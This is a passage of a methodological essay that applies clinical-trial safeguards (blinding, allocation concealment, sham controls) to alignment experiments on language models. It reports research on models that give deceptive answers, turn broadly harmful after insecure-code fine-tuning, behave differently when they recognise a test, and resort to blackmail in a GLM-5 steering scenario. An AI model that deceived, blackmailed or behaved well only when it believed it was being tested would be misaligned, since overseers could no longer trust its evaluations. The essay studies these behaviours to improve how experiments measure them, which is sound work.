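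The studies define objective outcomes differently. A hospital can count its admissions accurately, but a doctor decides on each one and may know which treatment the patient had. Savović and colleagues called such outcomes semi-objective, but had so few that they analysed them with the objective ones. Pitre and colleagues counted hospitalisation as objective, while MetaBLIND put clinicians' decisions in a separate category.

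Unblinded assessors probably exaggerate treatment effects on subjective outcomes. The strongest evidence comes from comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial, because those results are the hardest to explain any other way. The claim that objective outcomes are safe from this bias without blinding has weaker support.

### Harms, and bias that starts before the assessor

Most of this research is about benefits, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied side effects in *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*. They began with 10,069 trials and compared blinded with unblinded ones only where drug, dose and control treatment matched, which left about 80 trials for the questions about patients and clinicians. For harms, a ratio of odds ratios (ROR) below 1 means that the drug looked safer in the unblinded trials. The ROR was 0.68 (0.53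 to 0.88) when patients were not blinded and also 0.68 when clinicians were not. It was much the same for objective harms (0.69) as for subjective ones (0.66).

Lack of blinding among outcome assessors made no difference on average, with an ROR of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) in 858 trials. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because patients and clinicians are the ones who notice and report side effects. If a patient never mentions diarrhoea, a blinded panel that reads the file later will not find it. The result for patients and clinicians rests on few trials, and unmeasured differences between the trials could have contributed to it. It is still a reason not to rely on an outcome being objective, or on blinded assessors alone.

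Blind graders in an alignment experiment would likewise never see a bad answer that the engineers had already dismissed as a technical glitch.

### How much judgement alignment outcomes need

An alignment team should therefore look for every point where someone who knows the group assignment makes a choice that can change the recorded result. The table ranks six common outcomes from least to most judgement needed. The ranking shows the room for bias, which may not match the bias that occurs, since neither MetaBLIND nor Salazar's team could show that bias grows with subjectivity.

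| Outcome | What produces the verdict | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program runs code that the model wrote and checks what it does | Writing the tests, discarding faulty ones, rerunning crashes |
| Exact-match answers | A program compares the model's answer with a stored one | Finding the answer in the text, deciding which forms count, correcting the key |
| Classifier scores | A trained program gives each answer a number, such as a probability of harm | Labelling the examples it learned from, choosing the cut-off |
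| LLM-judge ratings | A language model applies written instructions | Wording the instructions, rechecking surprising verdicts, every borderline case |
| Human ratings of honesty | A person reads the answer and forms an opinion | The whole verdict |
| Explanations of a model's internals | A researcher proposes what some part of the network does | The verdict, and the choice of what to look for |

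Unit test results can be biased, even though the tests look as objective as a death certificate. Suppose the fictional team gives each copy of its model 500 programming tasks to check that the honesty training has not damaged other skills. Each copy passes 400. The engineers are puzzled by the treated copy's 100 failures and review only those. They find that the tests wrongly rejected working code in 20 cases, so they count these as passes. The treated copy now has 420 passes (84%) and the untreated one still has 400 (80%).

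All 20 corrections were right. The bias arose because the engineers knew which copy was which and looked for faulty tests only among one copy's failures. They would presumably have found about as many among the other's. The odds ratio for failure is (80/420) ÷ (100/400), or 0.76. Equal checking would have given about 1, so the ROR is also 0.76, almost the same as Wood's average for subjective outcomes. The team could have avoided this bias by shuffling both copies' failures together, without labels, before anyone looked for faulty tests.

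When answers are scored by exact match, it is often difficult to decide what the model's answer is. Honesty training might well make a model more open about its doubts. Suppose both copies are asked for the year of an event. The untreated copy writes "1912", and the treated copy writes that it was probably 1912 but might have been 1913. A strict script marks the second answer wrong, while a lenient one that looks for the right year anywhere in the text marks it correct. Either script is defensible, but someone who has seen both copies' answers knows which one would help the treated copy. Blinding does not address the separate problem of whether matching the stored answer is a good sign of honesty.

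A classifier applies the same calculation to every answer, whichever copy wrote it. But people choose the score above which an answer counts as harmful, and if they try several cut-offs after seeing the results by group, they can pick the one that shows the largest gain. An LLM judge is open to bias in more ways. Its prompt may reveal which copy wrote the answer, perhaps just through a file name. The engineers may also reread only the verdicts that disappoint them, as they did with the unit tests.

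Rating honesty is harder than checking facts, because a false answer is deceptive only if the model had the information to answer correctly, and the grader usually has to infer that from the text. A grader who knows that the model has had honesty training can easily attribute a false answer to ignorance rather than deception. The nearest equivalent in medicine is probably the depression scale, to which MetaBLIND gave its highest score for subjectivity.

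Explanations of a model's internals are the most open to this bias. A researcher might notice that a pattern of activity in the network tends to accompany deceptive answers, call it a sign of intent to deceive, and report that the training has weakened it. The same person may have chosen the pattern, named it and judged the change, without listing the possible verdicts in advance. A colleague can still blind part of this work by removing the labels from the recordings of both copies of the model and asking the researcher which copy shows less of the pattern on each prompt.

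## Assigning treatments so that nobody can foresee the next one

Blinding cannot correct for differences between groups that existed before treatment began. Random assignment prevents such differences, apart from those due to chance, but it requires researchers both to produce an unpredictable sequence of assignments and to hide it from whoever decides which patients join. Hill did both in 1948 with random numbers in sealed envelopes. According to the James Lind Library, he was also the first to distinguish the two tasks clearly, in a 1955 edition of his textbook.

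*Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (Schulz, 1995) describes an investigator who draws up a properly randomized list and then posts it on a bulletin board. Staff who read the list can steer patients into either group as easily as doctors could under alternation.

Suppose researchers test a useless drug on 200 patients. Half have a mild form of the disease, which kills 10% of them, and half have a severe form, which kills 30%. The recruiters read the list of upcoming assignments and steer a few patients, so the drug group gets 60 mild and 40 severe cases and the control group gets the reverse. On average, 18 patients die on the drug and 22 die without it, an odds ratio of 0.78. The list would still pass any test of randomness, and blinding everyone who treats the patients or counts the deaths would not change the result.

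### How staff have defeated the safeguards

In central randomisation, the recruiter contacts a trial office by phone or online, registers the patient, and only then learns the assignment. Alternatively, a pharmacy packs the treatments in identical numbered containers, following the random list, and the recruiter gives each patient the next container. A third method uses sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. The recruiter writes the patient's name on the next envelope before opening it. Schulz recommends putting carbon paper inside to copy the name onto the assignment card, and foil or cardboard to block light.

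Schulz learned how these methods fail by asking doctors. Over eight years, he and a colleague ran more than 20 workshops for junior doctors and academics, and asked who had worked out an assignment in advance or seen someone else do it. Participants usually stayed silent until the organisers promised anonymity, and then more than half at each workshop described at least one case. This doesn't mean half of all trials had the problem, because many participants had worked on several. Some had read the bulletin board. Others had compared the weight of envelopes, held them up to a light bulb, or opened one after another until they found the treatment they wanted. A few had taken opaque envelopes to the radiology department, where an intense lamp shone through them.

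The better methods failed less often, and when they did fail, the cause was usually a small lapse. The tablets or the labels on the numbered containers looked different for each treatment. Doctors phoned the central office and got the next few assignments at once. One pharmacy ran out of a drug over a weekend and gave everybody the other one. A doctor who could not decipher the containers in his trial searched the principal investigator's files for the assignment list, and a colleague who found him there helped him look. Schulz did not ask for motives, but few of these people seem to have set out to falsify a result, and one wanted practice at a particular operation.

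*Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial* (Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues, 2017) documents a case in a hernia trial from the 1990s. The new operation probably needed a longer anaesthetic, which made it less suitable for frail, older patients. The trial assigned its first 327 patients with sealed envelopes. Under three of the surgeons, the patients who had the new operation were much younger than the controls, with median ages of 57 against 72, 33 against 69, and 47 against 72. One surgeon had skipped envelopes 3, 11 and 16. The organisers switched to central telephone randomisation and dropped those three surgeons' patients from the final analysis. The age gaps disappeared after the switch, but the telephone system also balanced the groups by age as patients joined, so the equal ages do not prove that concealment had improved.

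Staff can also ignore the random list. KAZU (2018), a radio station, reported that in a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, the lead investigator at one site had put a whole village on the same diet without telling the rest of the team. Couples who joined together had also been given the same diet. The researchers withdrew their 2013 paper and published a reanalysis, *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet* (Estruch and colleagues, 2018). They got similar results after leaving out the 1,588 participants, out of 7,447, whose assignments they knew or suspected had broken the protocol. The finding now rests partly on statistical adjustment for differences that the researchers had measured, whereas randomisation would also have dealt with unmeasured differences.

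Recruiters can sometimes predict assignments without seeing the list. Many trials assign patients in blocks to keep the groups equal in size, for instance with two patients on each treatment in every block of four. If such a trial is unblinded, a recruiter who knows the block size can always work out the fourth assignment, and in a third of blocks the third one too, which makes a third of all assignments predictable. In a survey cited by Kennedy and colleagues, 16% of clinicians who had recruited for trials admitted keeping a log of past assignments to help them guess the next. Researchers can prevent this by varying the block size at random or, in large trials, by not using blocks. Readers can rarely check how predictable a trial's assignments were. *Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* examined 152 trials, and only three reported whether recruiters knew the earlier assignments.

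### Why concealment needed its own name

In the early 1980s, the American researcher Thomas Chalmers and his colleagues called hiding the sequence "randomization blinding". The term was confusing, because a trial could hide the sequence and still let every doctor and patient know the treatment afterwards. Kenneth Schulz, Iain Chalmers, David Grimes and Douglas Altman replaced the term with "allocation concealment" in *Assessing the quality of randomization from reports of controlled trials* (1994).

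There are three reasons to separate allocation concealment from blinding. Concealment prevents selection bias, while blinding mainly prevents bias in how people judge the outcomes. Concealment is also always possible, even when blinding isn't, as is often the case in trials such as those comparing surgery with a drug. Finally, selection bias affects every outcome in a trial, but blinding may protect only some of them. The second reason matters for alignment research because the engineers who train a model usually have to know which method they are using, but they can be kept from knowing it until they have chosen what to train.

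The same paper surveyed all 206 reports of randomised trials that four obstetrics and gynaecology journals published in 1990 and 1991. Only 23% described adequate concealment, 32% described an adequate way of producing the sequence, and 9% described both. In trials that had apparently used no blocks, the two groups were closer in size than expected by chance. Only 2% of the tests for differences between groups at the start of a trial were statistically significant, although chance alone should produce 5%. Some researchers may have evened out their groups by hand, or left comparisons that showed a difference out of their reports.

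### How much poor concealment distorts results

Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues (1995), in *Empirical evidence of bias*, analysed 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated odds ratios by 41% on average compared with adequately concealed trials on the same question (a ratio of odds ratios, or ROR, of 0.59). The exaggeration was 30% in trials whose reports left concealment unclear, and 17% in trials that were not double-blind. The analysis adjusted for other aspects of trial quality, which reduces confounding but cannot rule it out.

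Later estimates of the bias are much smaller. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled seven studies and found an ROR of 0.90 for inadequate or unclear concealment. Wang and colleagues estimated it at 0.92 (0.88 to 0.97), compared with 0.69 for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes. The 1995 trials came from a single specialty, and trials that concealed the sequence properly but did not report doing so may dilute the later figures. On average, though, poor concealment now looks like a smaller problem than unblinded assessment.

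The 2016 review also found the bias only in subjective outcomes (ROR 0.80), not in deaths (1.02). Other faults in the badly concealed trials probably explain part of this, as with the same pattern in Wood's data. Patients' ages are better evidence of steering, because no treatment can change them. *Poor allocation concealment methods are associated with heterogeneity in age* (2019) looked at trials that four leading medical journals published in 2017 and 2018. About a third of the variation in age differences between groups went beyond chance in trials with inadequate concealment, compared with practically none in trials with good or adequate concealment.

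Steering can also work against a treatment, which is not visible in the averages. A doctor who believes in a new drug may save it for the sickest patients, which makes the drug look worse than it is. *The unpredictability paradox* (Kunz and Oxman, 1998) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that failure to conceal a random sequence can exaggerate an effect, hide it or reverse it. But most of those studies compared randomised trials with non-randomised ones. Only two isolated concealment, and both found that poor concealment enlarged the effect on average. A later Cochrane version of the review reports that estimates without concealment were sometimes larger than those with it and sometimes similar.

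*In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* objects that a claim of bias in an unpredictable direction cannot be falsified. But the claim does make one testable prediction, that results should vary more among badly concealed trials. Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Allocation concealment in randomised trials*, report that the results of the worst-concealed trials were scattered widely above and below those of better-concealed ones. In the larger BRANDO collection, the scatter increased only slightly. So there is little evidence that poor concealment often hides a real benefit, but a reader who learns that staff could see the allocation list still cannot safely correct the result.

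### When people are assigned to use an AI system

All of this applies when the participants are people and the treatment is access to an AI system. Suppose a company randomises its programmers to work with or without a coding assistant. A manager who knows that the next programmer registered will get the assistant can register an enthusiast and hold back a sceptic for the control group. The company can prevent this by having the manager register each programmer before a central system releases the assignment.

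Schools and companies may prefer to randomise whole classes or teams, because colleagues share tools. This makes concealment harder if people join after their group has been assigned. *Methodological bias in cluster randomised trials* describes a review of 36 medical trials that randomised groups. Recruitment could have been biased in 15 of them, and seven of those showed signs of bias, such as different rates of consent. A school that tests an AI tutor should therefore enrol pupils before randomising classes.

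### When the model is the subject

Copies of a model are identical, so a team cannot favour a new method by giving it the better copy. But the team makes many other choices that can favour one method. It chooses the base model (the model before the training under test), the seed (a number that fixes random details of a training run, such as the order of the examples) and the checkpoint to test (one of the copies saved during training). It also chooses which prompts to use and which runs to exclude as failures.

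Suppose the fictional team compares its honesty training with an older method, the baseline, and the two are equally good. With either method, a run produces an average of 150 deceptive answers out of 500, with a standard deviation of 15 between runs. The team trains one model with the baseline. It trains five with the new method, each from a different seed, because it is still adjusting that method, and reports the best run.

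If run scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best of five, in standard deviations above the mean, is

E = ∫ x · 5 φ(x) Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a run scores below x. The formula has a factor of 5 because any of the five runs could be the best, and a fourth power because the other four must all score lower. The best run therefore averages about 1.16 × 15, or 17, fewer deceptive answers than the baseline. The new method also scores better than the baseline five times out of six, since the single baseline run has a one-in-six chance of being the best of six equally good runs.

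| Runs of the new method, best one reported | Expected gain in standard deviations | Expected gain in deceptive answers | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 17 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 28 | 95% |

Choosing among 20 checkpoints of one run usually gains less than the last row shows, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Retesting the chosen model on new prompts removes only part of the error. It removes any advantage the run had because the first prompts happened to suit it. But if the seed produced a more honest model, that advantage will remain, even though the baseline might also have produced one with five attempts. The team can either report the average of all runs for both methods or compare the best of five runs from each.

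This resembles running five trials and publishing one. Medical researchers would not strictly call it selection bias, because the choice comes after the treatment. Concealment alone can't prevent it, so the team also has to commit in advance to counting every run.

Concealment in the original sense matters again when people test a model by trying to provoke deception in conversation. If testers know that the treated copy is next, they can open with an easy attack. They should have to submit their planned attack before the system connects them to a copy.

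### A procedure for concealed assignment

The key is the record of which run got which method. It should be held by someone outside the project who trains nothing, runs no prompts and grades nothing. Schulz makes the same demand of whoever prepares the list in a trial. For five seeds and two methods, the procedure could be:

1. The team records the base model, the five seeds, the prompts, the checkpoint it will test (say, the last one) and the conditions for excluding a run.
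2. The team registers ten runs, two for each seed, and states which engineer and which machines will handle each. Nobody can withdraw or swap a run after this.
3. The key holder randomly picks one run in each pair for the new method and the other for the baseline, and stores the key where the team cannot read it.
4. The key holder releases the assignments to the training program only after the team has registered all ten runs. Otherwise, the first assignment in a pair would give away the second.
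5. If a run crashes, the engineers restart it with the same seed and method. The team reports all ten runs, including any that it excludes.
6. The key holder passes the answers to the graders under new code names, and opens the key once the verdicts are final.

Using each seed for both methods stops the team from saving a promising seed for the new method. Choosing at random within each pair stops the team from giving the new method to the more careful engineer. The engineers may later recognise the method from the training logs. That would break the blinding but not the concealment, because by then they can no longer change what they registered.

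The key holder must also generate the assignments in a way that the team cannot reproduce. Programmers often fix the seed of a random number generator so that others can repeat their work. If the assignment script is in a shared folder with its seed written in it, anyone can run it beforehand and see the whole list. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used guideline for reporting trials, advises locking the list away even from the person who generated it when nobody outside the project is available. A small team could have an automated service generate the key and withhold it from everyone until the verdicts are in.

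## Choosing an inert comparison: placebos, sham surgery and control training

Random assignment gives a trial two similar groups, but researchers still have to decide what the comparison group gets. If it gets nothing, a difference at the end could be due to anything that came with the treatment. People who have an operation, for example, also expect to feel better, spend more time with doctors and nurses, and go through an anaesthetic and a period of rest. A placebo or sham gives the comparison group all of this too, so the groups differ only in the ingredient that is supposed to work.

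*Use of Placebo and Nonoperative Control Groups in Surgical Trials* (Karjalainen, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2022) divides the improvement after an operation into specific effects, which come from the operation's key step, and nonspecific effects. Nonspecific effects include the placebo effect, which comes from expectation and contact with carers, as well as changes that would have happened anyway. Some patients recover naturally. Others show regression to the mean. People tend to join a trial when their symptoms are worse than usual, so their next measurement is likely to be better even without treatment.

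An untreated group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but not for expectation, attention or the steps of an operation that are not being tested. Its members also know they are untreated, so researchers cannot blind them.

A sham should leave out only the ingredient claimed to work, as Haygarth's wooden rods left out only the metal. Researchers therefore have to specify that ingredient, and an operation may have several candidates.

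### The main sham-controlled trials

*A controlled trial of arthroscopic surgery for osteoarthritis of the knee* (2002) tested two operations that surgeons were using to treat worn knees through small cuts. Lavage rinses the joint, and débridement also trims damaged tissue. The researchers assigned 180 patients to lavage, débridement or a sham, in which the surgeon cut the skin and acted out a débridement without putting any instrument into the joint. After two years, average pain on a scale from 0 to 100 was 53.7 with lavage, 51.4 with débridement and 51.6 with the sham. The confidence intervals excluded any difference large enough to matter to patients.

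The CSAW trial added an untreated group. It tested shoulder decompression, in which surgeons remove bone and soft tissue that they believe is rubbing against a tendon. Surgeons in England did this operation 2,523 times in 2000 and 21,355 times in 2010. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, assigned 313 patients to decompression, to a sham in which the surgeon inspected the joint but removed nothing, or to no treatment. After six months, average scores for pain and function (48 is best) were 32.7 for decompression, 34.2 for the sham and 29.4 for no treatment.

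Without the sham group, the trial would have shown a statistically significant benefit of 2.8 points (0.5 to 5.2) after adjustment, and surgeons would have credited it to the removal of bone. But the sham group, which had no bone removed, did at least as well. It is unclear why both surgical groups did better than the untreated group, because surgical patients also had physiotherapy and untreated patients knew they were not being treated. By six months, 42% of the sham group and 23% of the decompression group had not had their assigned procedure, which could have hidden a real difference between them. However, a second trial, *Subacromial decompression versus diagnostic arthroscopy for shoulder impingement*, also found no relevant benefit after two years.

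Renal denervation is meant to lower blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidney arteries with a heated catheter. In two early trials, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) fell by 22 and 28 mm Hg. Doctors in more than 80 countries already offered the procedure when *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension* (Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues, 2014) reported the results of the SYMPLICITY HTN-3 trial. The trial randomised 535 patients, two to denervation for every one to a sham procedure, in which doctors X-rayed the arteries but applied no heat. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 14.1 mm Hg with denervation and 11.7 with the sham, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

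Patients needed a blood pressure reading of at least 160 to join, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the fall in the sham group. It may not explain all of it, because the control patients' pressure did not fall in an earlier unblinded trial. Perhaps the sham patients took their pills more reliably than those controls did, or perhaps staff in the earlier trial, who knew which patients were controls, recorded higher readings for them.

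The ORBITA trial tested stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, in people with angina, the chest pain this narrowing causes. *Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* reports that 200 patients had their drugs adjusted over six weeks, and then 105 had the real procedure and 95 had a placebo procedure. Six weeks later, the stent group's exercise time had improved by only 16.6 seconds more than the placebo group's (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 42.0).

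### Why the second stent trial came out differently

A sham control does not always show that an operation is useless, despite the impression these four trials give, and the sequel to ORBITA is a counterexample. According to *Achieving Optimal Medical Therapy*, patients in the first ORBITA trial were taking a median of three angina drugs by the time they were randomised. That trial therefore measured what a stent adds to intensive drug treatment, and could not show whether a stent relieves angina on its own.

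*A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley et al., 2023) reports the ORBITA-2 trial, in which patients stopped taking their angina drugs. The trial randomised 301 people to stents or a placebo procedure. All had reported angina during the previous two weeks and had tests showing a poor blood supply to the heart. During the procedure, they all wore headphones playing music and were too deeply sedated to respond to speech or touch. The placebo group simply stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes. Patients then recorded their symptoms daily on a phone for 12 weeks. At the end, those with stents averaged 0.3 episodes of angina a day, against 0.7 with the placebo, and their exercise time had improved by 59.5 seconds more than the placebo group's.

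The results of the two trials are compatible, because a treatment can work by itself and still add little when combined with three others. Alignment researchers face the same choice. If the fictional team adds its honesty training to a model that the company has already trained heavily for honesty, a null result is weak evidence about the method itself. The team should test the method on a model without that earlier training to find out whether it works at all, and on the company's product to find out whether it improves the product.

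Renal denervation has partly recovered too. *Ultrasound renal denervation for hypertension* (2021) concluded that an ultrasound version might become an alternative to adding more drugs if its effect lasts.

Larger collections of trials show similarly mixed results. *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery* (Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 53 trials. The placebo group improved in 39 of them, and surgery beat the placebo in about half, usually by a small margin.

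In 100 trials, Karjalainen and colleagues found little evidence that belief in the treatment explains the improvement after sham surgery. Nonspecific effects made up about two-thirds of the improvement after real surgery, but most of them seem to have been natural recovery and regression to the mean. In the three trials that had both a sham group and a group with no operation, the sham group did better by only 0.13 standard deviations (−0.26 to 0.51). Among the other trials, those without a sham did not consistently report larger benefits from surgery. Vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a broken vertebra, was an exception, with a benefit about one standard deviation larger in trials without a sham.

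Karjalainen and colleagues conclude that if an operation works no better than no treatment, a sham trial may be unnecessary. This matters because shams can injure people. In ORBITA, a measuring wire caused complications in four placebo patients, who then needed the real procedure. A sham for a language model mostly just uses computing time, so alignment teams have less reason to omit it.

### Inert comparisons for a model

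Any further training or added text may change a model's answers, and this effect of intervening at all is the closest thing to a placebo effect in these experiments. The analogy doesn't require assuming that a model hopes to benefit from its training. The table applies the rule to five common experiments.

| Experiment | Inert comparison | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to be honest | The same number of training steps on unrelated data of the same length and format | Any further training would have changed the answers |
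| Adding an instruction to the prompt | Unrelated text of equal length | Any extra text would have done it |
| Steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations (its internal numbers) | A random vector of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would have done it |
| Training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations | The same probe trained on random labels | The probe memorised the answers during its own training |
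| Describing a network's internals with an interpretability tool | The same tool on an untrained network | The tool finds such patterns in any network |

Suppose the fictional team trains the treated copy on 2,000 conversations in which an assistant admits what it doesn't know. It trains a third copy, the sham copy, for the same number of steps on 2,000 equally long conversations about cooking. To detect small differences, it now tests each copy on 5,000 prompts. Blind graders mark 1,300 of the untreated copy's answers as deceptive (26%), 1,150 of the sham copy's (23%) and 1,100 of the treated copy's (22%). The treated copy gave 200 fewer deceptive answers than the untreated copy, but the sham copy gave 150 fewer, perhaps because the cooking conversations taught it to give shorter answers with fewer claims. The difference of 50 between the treated and sham copies is small enough to be due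 to chance.

Jan Betley and colleagues used control training of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions that had nothing to do with code. A copy trained on secure code almost never did, so training on code in general could not be the cause. The researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but in these examples the users asked for it for a good reason, such as a security class. That copy almost never gave such answers either. This second control matters more because it shows that the insecure code alone did not cause the harmful answers.

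The LessWrong post *latent introspection and other open source introspection* describes a test of whether models notice tampering with their activations. Some prompts included a document explaining how information flows through such a model. The control prompts instead included an equal length of lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. Ordinary prose on another subject might be a better sham, because nonsense is unusual and could itself change how a model responds. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar control in 2023, replacing a model's written reasoning with rows of dots. The dots did not raise its accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning does not come from extra length alone.

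In a steering experiment, researchers change the activations h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. They often calculate v by subtracting the model's average activations on one kind of text from those on another. The sham control uses h + αr, where r is a random vector of the same length as v. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matches the size of the sham change to that of the steering change at every position in the text. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the control is a run with α set to zero. That run detects differences caused by the software, but a random vector is still needed to detect the effect of disturbing the activations.

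A commenter on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, another forum post, compared the post's steering vector with a random one. The agreeableness score was 77 for the unsteered model, 62 with the post's vector and 78 with the random one. The power-seeking score rose from 19 to 33 with the post's vector and to 24 with the random one, so about a third of the apparent effect may come simply from disturbing the model. This was a quick replication with one random vector, and the smaller differences may be noise.

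In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a control for probes in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it. The model cannot contain these labels, so a probe's accuracy on them measures how much the probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on real and on random labels selectivity. When the real labels were parts of speech, a simple linear probe and a small neural network both scored about 97%. On random labels they scored about 71% and 93%, so the neural network's 97% is much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the model represents parts of speech.

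The comparison with untrained networks goes back to Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018. They studied saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's classification. Some kinds of map hardly changed when they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, so those maps could not explain what the network had learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. These tools break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to a concept. A language model describes each feature, and the description scores well if it predicts which text activates the feature. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9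 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. Scores for the trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models.

Another measurement did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, while in randomised models they mostly kept responding to one or a few. A team that wants to show that honesty training changed a model's concepts could therefore use an untrained network to choose its measurement before comparing the treated and untreated copies.

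### When the sham is not inert

A sham that contains some of the active ingredient can hide a real effect. The CSAW sham included rinsing the joint (lavage), so a surgeon who thinks rinsing relieves pain could object that both groups were treated. The knee trial avoided this objection by having a separate group that received only the rinsing. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2016), in *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery*, counted only shams that should produce no physiological response in the treated part of the body. Even against these shams, eight of ten trials failed to show that the real operation was better.

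*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is open to a similar objection, because one of its shams could learn a good deal. The team fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the knowledge stored in a model. In one version, which matched full training on interpretability, each feature's direction could still turn about 37 degrees from its random starting point, to a cosine similarity of 0.8. That is enough to reach a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a direction unrelated to the starting point. The team's test on artificial data avoids the problem because the true features were known. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them in the more realistic setting, while still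 reproducing the data fairly well.

A sham can also do harm, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of harmless instructions raised its rate of harmful answers from about 6% to 32%. If the fictional team's cooking conversations had raised the sham copy's count of deceptive answers to 1,500, the honesty training would appear to prevent 400 of them, twice the difference of 200 from the untreated copy. The team should therefore report results for all three copies, as CSAW did for its three groups.

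Steering is the most awkward case so far, because a control vector meant to be inert can change the model's behaviour. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that this sometimes led to more misaligned responses. The obvious interpretation is that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that a control vector made from two sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector aimed at test awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf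 led the model to state that it was in a test and refrain.

It is better to conclude that one sham is too few than to conclude, as Smith does, that unrelated vectors are invalid as a baseline. The book vector worked as a sham should, because it showed that even a large change in blackmail cannot be credited to a vector's meaning on size alone. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real gaming of tests, but wants more evidence.

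Researchers could get some of that evidence by trying many unrelated vectors of the same size and seeing where the targeted one ranks. If k of n unrelated vectors have an effect at least as large, the probability of so high a rank by chance is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 19 unrelated vectors, the targeted one must beat them all to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The unrelated vectors should come from pairs of real sentences, as the book vector did. A random direction may miss everything the model uses, which would make it too easy to beat.

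### Shams and tuned baselines

A treatment can outperform its sham and still be a poor choice. In ORBITA-2, stents increased exercise time by 59.5 seconds more than the placebo did. Rajkumar and colleagues point out that a full dose of a single angina drug increases it by 48 to 55 seconds. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different trials, but it is more useful than the sham comparison to a patient choosing between a pill and a procedure.

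For an alignment method, the equivalent of the pill is the best existing alternative, such as a carefully written instruction to be honest. The team should make this alternative as effective as it can, whereas a sham should do nothing. A sham should normally share the new method's settings, such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), so that only the ingredient being tested differs. An alternative training method needs its own settings, because a learning rate that suits the new method may make the older one perform poorly.

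The team should also put equal effort into finding those settings for each method. If it tries 20 settings for its own method but runs the older one once with the published defaults, its method gets much the same unfair advantage as if the team had reported the best of 20 runs. If the team chose the settings by looking at the treated copy's scores, the sham needs as many attempts as the treated copy had.

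Suppose the team does all this on its 5,000 prompts and gets 1,300 deceptive answers from the sham copy, 1,100 from the treated copy and 1,050 from the untreated copy with a well-tuned instruction. The honesty training works, but the instruction does at least as well and needs no training. The team should next give the instruction to both the treated and sham copies to see whether the training reduces deception further when the instruction is present.

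## Keeping the patient, or the tested model, unaware

A sham treatment controls for expectation only as long as patients cannot tell it from the real one. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) describes patients who discover that they are on the placebo and exaggerate their complaints, stop following the protocol or get treatment elsewhere. Patients who know they have the new drug may play down mild side effects.

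In unblinded trials, control patients drop out more often than treated ones, a gap that well-blinded trials usually avoid. Uneven dropout can bias the result in either direction. If the sickest controls leave to find a better treatment, the remaining controls look healthier and the drug looks worse than it is. The drug looks better than it is if the controls who leave are the ones who feel well and see no reason to stay.

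Monaghan and colleagues cite a review in which unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations when they reported their own outcomes, more than twice the 0.23 that Hróbjartsson's group found for unblinded assessors. The true figure may be lower, at least for surgery, since Karjalainen's team found a gap of only about 0.13 between patients who had sham surgery and those who had no operation.

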